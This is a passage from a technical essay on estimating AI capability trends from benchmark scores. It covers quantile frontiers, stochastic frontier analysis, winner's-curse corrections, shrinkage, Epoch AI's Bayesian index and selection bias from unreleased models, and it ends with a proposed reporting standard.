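Coverage stayed within 2 points of the target from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning). The boundary moved up on the hardest level of MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries again held on most tasks. The main exception was mathematics, where scores had risen mostly among the models with the most compute.

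Stability from one quarter to the next does not rule out a large change over several years. In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable accuracy of a 13B model rose between the earliest and latest dates in the data from 0.03 to 0.94 on the MATH questions and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks. Some of that rise could come from compute, since a developer can train a model of the same size on more tokens.

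The method doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues chose models that would give the most precise estimate of the curve and spread them across the compute range. They recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### What a high quantile cannot fix

The 0.98 quantile of a small band is its maximum. With 20 models, raising the boundary by one point towards the best model reduces that model's pinball loss by 0.98 and adds at most 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 for the others, so the loss is lowest when the boundary reaches the top score. A smooth curve can use data from neighbouring compute levels, but with 200 models in total, only about four would lie above it. A quantile of 0.8 or 0.9 is safer for data sets of this size.

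Quantiles can't correct for models missing from the data, but a high quantile is less sensitive than the mean to missing weak models. If developers publish only the better half of their models, the 0.98 quantile of the published models is the 0.99 quantile of all models. With a standard deviation of 6 points, this selection raises the 0.98 quantile by 1.6 points and the mean by 4.8. If developers instead withhold the best 5%, the 0.98 quantile of the remaining models is 3.4 points too low.

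A quantile also rises if many models train on material that resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 models by comparing their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, with those on the older MATH-500 test. Models released after the contest scored somewhat higher on it than their MATH-500 results predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

### Stochastic frontier analysis

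A high quantile of observed scores includes luck, because some models exceed the boundary only through measurement error. Stochastic frontier analysis tries to separate the two. The economists Dennis Aigner, Knox Lovell and Peter Schmidt introduced it in 1977 to estimate how much output firms could produce from given inputs. For benchmark scores, the model would be

score = frontier + v − u,

where the frontier depends on compute, v is noise that can raise or lower the score, and u is a shortfall that can only lower it. The shortfall might come from poor data or careless tuning. In the standard version, v is normal and u is half-normal, which means that it has the distribution of a normal variable with its minus signs removed. The analyst estimates the frontier and the two spreads together by maximum likelihood.

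Suppose the frontier is at 70%, the noise has an SD of 3 points, and the normal variable behind the shortfall has an SD of 6. The average model then scores 65.2%. A model that scores 72% has an expected ability of 68.3%, with the other 3.7 points attributed to luck. The 0.98 quantile of observed scores would be 73.7%, well above the frontier. Testing more models makes the frontier estimate more precise but does not raise it.

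The method separates noise from shortfalls by the shape of the distribution. Noise is symmetric and shortfalls are not, so the scores should have a longer tail below the average than above it. If a few outstanding models create a longer tail above, the estimated shortfall drops to zero and the frontier becomes an ordinary line through the average scores. Even when the statistical model is correct, about one in ten samples of 50 AI models would be skewed the wrong way, given the spreads in the example. An evaluator can make the estimate more reliable by measuring the noise separately, using repeated runs and the number of questions.

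The analyst must also assume how the shortfall changes with compute. If developers tune large models more carefully than small ones, the large models fall less far below the frontier. A fit that assumes equal shortfalls would then make the frontier too steep. The frontier can also move as training methods improve, so a fit to several years of data needs a term for release date.

### Choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another

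To estimate how good the current leader is, an analyst can use half the questions to pick the top-scoring model and report that model's score on the other half. Luck on the first half then doesn't affect the reported score. Repeating this with the halves swapped and averaging the two results uses all the data.

Using only half the questions to choose the leading model makes the choice less reliable. In the earlier example with ten models, true abilities had an SD of 4 points and measurement errors an SD of 3. Ranking the models on all the questions picked one whose ability was, on average, 4.9 points above the mean. With half as many questions, the SD of the errors rises to 4.2 points, and the chosen model's ability averages 4.2 points above the mean. The split estimate is therefore a little lower than the ability of the model that leads on all the questions, but the difference should stay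 about the same over time if the measurement noise, the spread of abilities and the number of models do.

Related questions belong in the same half. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories, so a random split would put tasks from the same repository in both halves. A model that happened to suit one large repository would then have an advantage in both. Splitting doesn't help if developers have tuned their models on the whole benchmark.

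Xu and colleagues avoid choosing on half the data by estimating the luck and subtracting it. For SWE-bench Verified, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the new leader's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

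The resulting 0.9-point correction lowers the two leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains captures more of the bias. The original scores already include luck, which influences who wins each new ranking and hides part of that bias. If all the models are equally able and their scores are roughly normal, drawing m of N tasks recovers 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true bias, which is 71% with all 500 tasks and 81% with 268.

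Two tests by Xu and colleagues gave similar results. In the split-half check described earlier, the correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulated data with known abilities, it reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. They caution that it can overcorrect when real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also doesn't account for variation between runs, because it reuses each model's existing answers.

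Correcting the leader's score does not settle which model is best. In the resampled rankings, the two tied leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates finding the best option from estimating its value, and finds that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. Estimating a trend requires an accurate value at each date, even if two models are practically tied.

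Like shrinkage, these methods remove luck but not the real gain from having more models. An analyst can remove that gain too by first correcting for luck and then comparing equal numbers of models or a fixed quantile.

### Using the size of the lead

The size of the winner's lead also helps indicate whether it was lucky. A model that wins by 10 points would probably have won anyway, whereas one that wins by half a point may have needed a lucky score. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives estimates and confidence intervals for options chosen because they scored highest. Its example is a choice between job-training programmes based on their estimated effects on earnings.

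One of their approaches is to consider only the cases in which the same option wins. If errors are independent and normal, the winner's score then follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's score. The estimate is the ability for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The next table applies this to a benchmark with a standard error of 3 points and a runner-up at 75%.

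| Winner's score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 75.5% | 63.5% |
| 76% | 70.5% |
| 78% | 77.1% |
| 85% | 85.0% |

A clear winner needs no correction, but the estimate for a near-tie is far too low. With a lead of half a point, very different abilities fit the data almost equally well, so the estimate becomes extremely unstable. In their working paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also propose hybrid intervals, which limit the length of the interval when the leaders are close. These combine this approach with a more conservative one and guarantee accuracy only on average over the options that might have won.

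Frontier trends contain many near-ties, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.29 ECI points over GPT-5. An analyst could treat each record-setter as a winner against all earlier releases and correct its score before fitting the line. Doubtful records would then have wide intervals and little weight in the fit. The calculation becomes difficult with many models and correlated errors because it involves a truncated normal distribution in many dimensions, as *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) notes.

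Related methods correct estimates for more than the top position. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) corrects every position in a league table, since estimates near the bottom tend to be too low. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers the top k options and mentions leaderboards as a use. Its method adds a little randomness to the selection, which shortens the confidence intervals, and it still chooses almost as well as an ordinary ranking.

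### Shrinking scores towards the trend

A hierarchical model estimates the trend and every model's ability together. It treats each ability as the value of the trend at that model's date or compute plus an individual deviation, and each score as the ability plus measurement error:

ability = a + b × x + deviation, score = ability + error.

The shrinkage formula given earlier then pulls each score towards the trend instead of a group average, where τ is the SD of the deviations and s is the SD of the errors. Suppose the trend predicts 60 for a new model, τ is 4 and s is 3. A score of 70 becomes 60 + 16/(16 + 9) × 10 = 66.4. If more questions reduce s to 1, the same score becomes 69.4.

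The fitted model also provides an upper line that depends on neither noise nor the number of attempts. If true abilities are normal around the trend, a tenth of models lie above

a + b × x + 1.28 × τ.

With τ = 4, this line runs 5.1 points above the typical model. The 0.9 quantile of the observed scores would be 6.4 points above the typical model, because the scores include measurement error. Releasing more models of the same kind would make the estimates of a, b and τ more precise without raising the line.

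However, a hierarchical model also shrinks the estimates for genuine breakthroughs. If the model that scored 70 really had an ability of 70, the estimate of 66.4 would be 3.6 points too low. Repeated runs, additional questions, and a distribution that allows for occasional large deviations all reduce this error. Estimating τ also requires enough models around each date, and copies of one base model can make the spread look smaller than it is.

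### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of its capabilities index on 4 November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry and Álvarez (2026) write that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The fit produces thousands of sets of plausible values for all the models. If model A is ahead of model B in 80% of them, the probability that A is more capable is 80%.

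The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. According to Epoch AI's methodology, a score has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's SD at μ = 50%. If σ_b is 10 points, the SD falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90%. A surprising result on a noisy benchmark therefore affects a model's rating less than one on a reliable benchmark.

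A Bayesian fit does not necessarily shrink the leading models' estimates, though. Epoch AI uses hierarchical distributions for the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels, but gives each model's capability a flat prior, which treats all values over a wide range as equally plausible beforehand. The fit therefore doesn't pull the estimate for a model with lucky scores towards those of other models released at the same time. This choice makes sense because, if the index were built on the assumption that newer models tend to be better, a trend fitted to it would partly reproduce that assumption.

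Picking the best model separately in each set of plausible values would make the winner's curse worse. If ten equally able models have independent errors with an SD of 3 points, the highest estimate is 4.6 points too high on average. The plausible values scatter around these estimates with an SD of another 3 points, so the highest value in each set is 6.5 points too high on average. An analyst can instead fit a hierarchical trend to the published index, using each score's uncertainty as its measurement error.

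Scores of 100% create another problem for the newest models. The statistical distribution that Epoch AI uses cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9% in the fit. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on this choice. The choice could matter because, under the formula for expected scores, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 11 ECI points higher than an expected score of 99%. Results from other benchmarks limit the effect on a model's rating, but the strongest models reach 100% most often, so the choice could affect the top of the trend most.

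### Selection models and the release rule

Selection models correct for unreleased models by including the developer's decision in the statistics. If all trained models have scores with density f(x), and a model that scores x has a probability r(x) of being released, the density of the released scores is

f(x) × r(x) / R,

where R is the share of all trained models that developers release. The analyst assumes a form for r(x) and finds the distribution of all trained models that best explains the released scores.

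In the earlier example, the release threshold was 56, the SD was 6 points and the true mean rose by 6 points a year, but the average released model improved by only 3.0 points a year. An analyst who knows the threshold and the SD can use the released averages of 59.2, 60.8, 63.7 and 68.3 to recover the true means of 50, 56, 62 and 68. If the analyst instead assumes a threshold of 54, the estimated means are 55.0, 58.4, 62.9 and 68.2, and the slope is 4.4 points a year. A two-point error in the threshold leaves more than half of the bias.

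A strict threshold leaves a visible edge in the data, with many scores just above it and none below. Developers also consider price, safety and competition, so the real release rule is probably gradual and leaves no such edge. An analyst who knows the release probabilities r(x) can weight each model by 1/r(x). Suppose developers release every model above 56 but only a quarter of those below, and the released models score 52, 58, 60 and 62. Their average is 58. Counting the model that scored 52 four times, to represent three unreleased models like it, lowers the average to 55.4. Weighting cannot help if developers never release models below the threshold, because the data then contain none of those models to weight.

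Scientific journals create the same problem when they prefer striking results. In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, Andrews and Kasy use either systematic replications or collections of related studies to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. They also provide corrected estimates and confidence sets for cases where the publication probabilities are known. For AI benchmarks, the closest equivalent to a replication project would be to have an outside evaluator test a developer's unreleased models along with the released ones. METR's access to Anthropic came close, but it did not cover every model Anthropic trained.

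Without such evidence, the estimated slope can depend almost entirely on the assumed selection rule. In the earlier example of a threshold that follows the best model, the same five releases are consistent with either progress of 3.3 points a year or no progress. The shrinking steps between releases slightly favour no progress, but real progress can also slow down. An analyst who uses a selection model should therefore report the slope under several plausible rules.

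### A reporting standard

The following standard would let readers see how much a trend depends on selection:

- Show every tested model as a point, with its uncertainty, and highlight the record-setters. If the plot shows only the records, readers can't judge how far they are from the typical model.
- State the number of runs behind each point and the rule for combining runs and settings. For each band or period, give the number of models, the number of base models they descend from, and the number of private variants if the developer has disclosed it. Include the date of the data as well, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index value can shift when new results for other models enter the fit.
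- Fit a central and an upper summary to the same models, such as the median and the 0.9 quantile, or the mean and the expected best of five. To combine a few runs over many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the scores. It is less affected by outliers than the mean and varies less than the median, which needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable on their Atari games.
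- Repeat the selection in every bootstrap sample. Draw the models first, keeping versions of one base model together, then draw one set of questions for all of them and a set of runs for each. Find the records or the boundary again and refit the line. The spread of the resulting slopes gives the uncertainty. Their average is not a corrected estimate, because each new selection adds luck to scores that already contain some. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with only three runs.
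- Mark periods without records. Draw the best score as a flat line up to the date of the latest test, and state how many models evaluators have tested since the last record. A year without a record means little if nobody tested a strong model, and much more if thirty strong models fell short.
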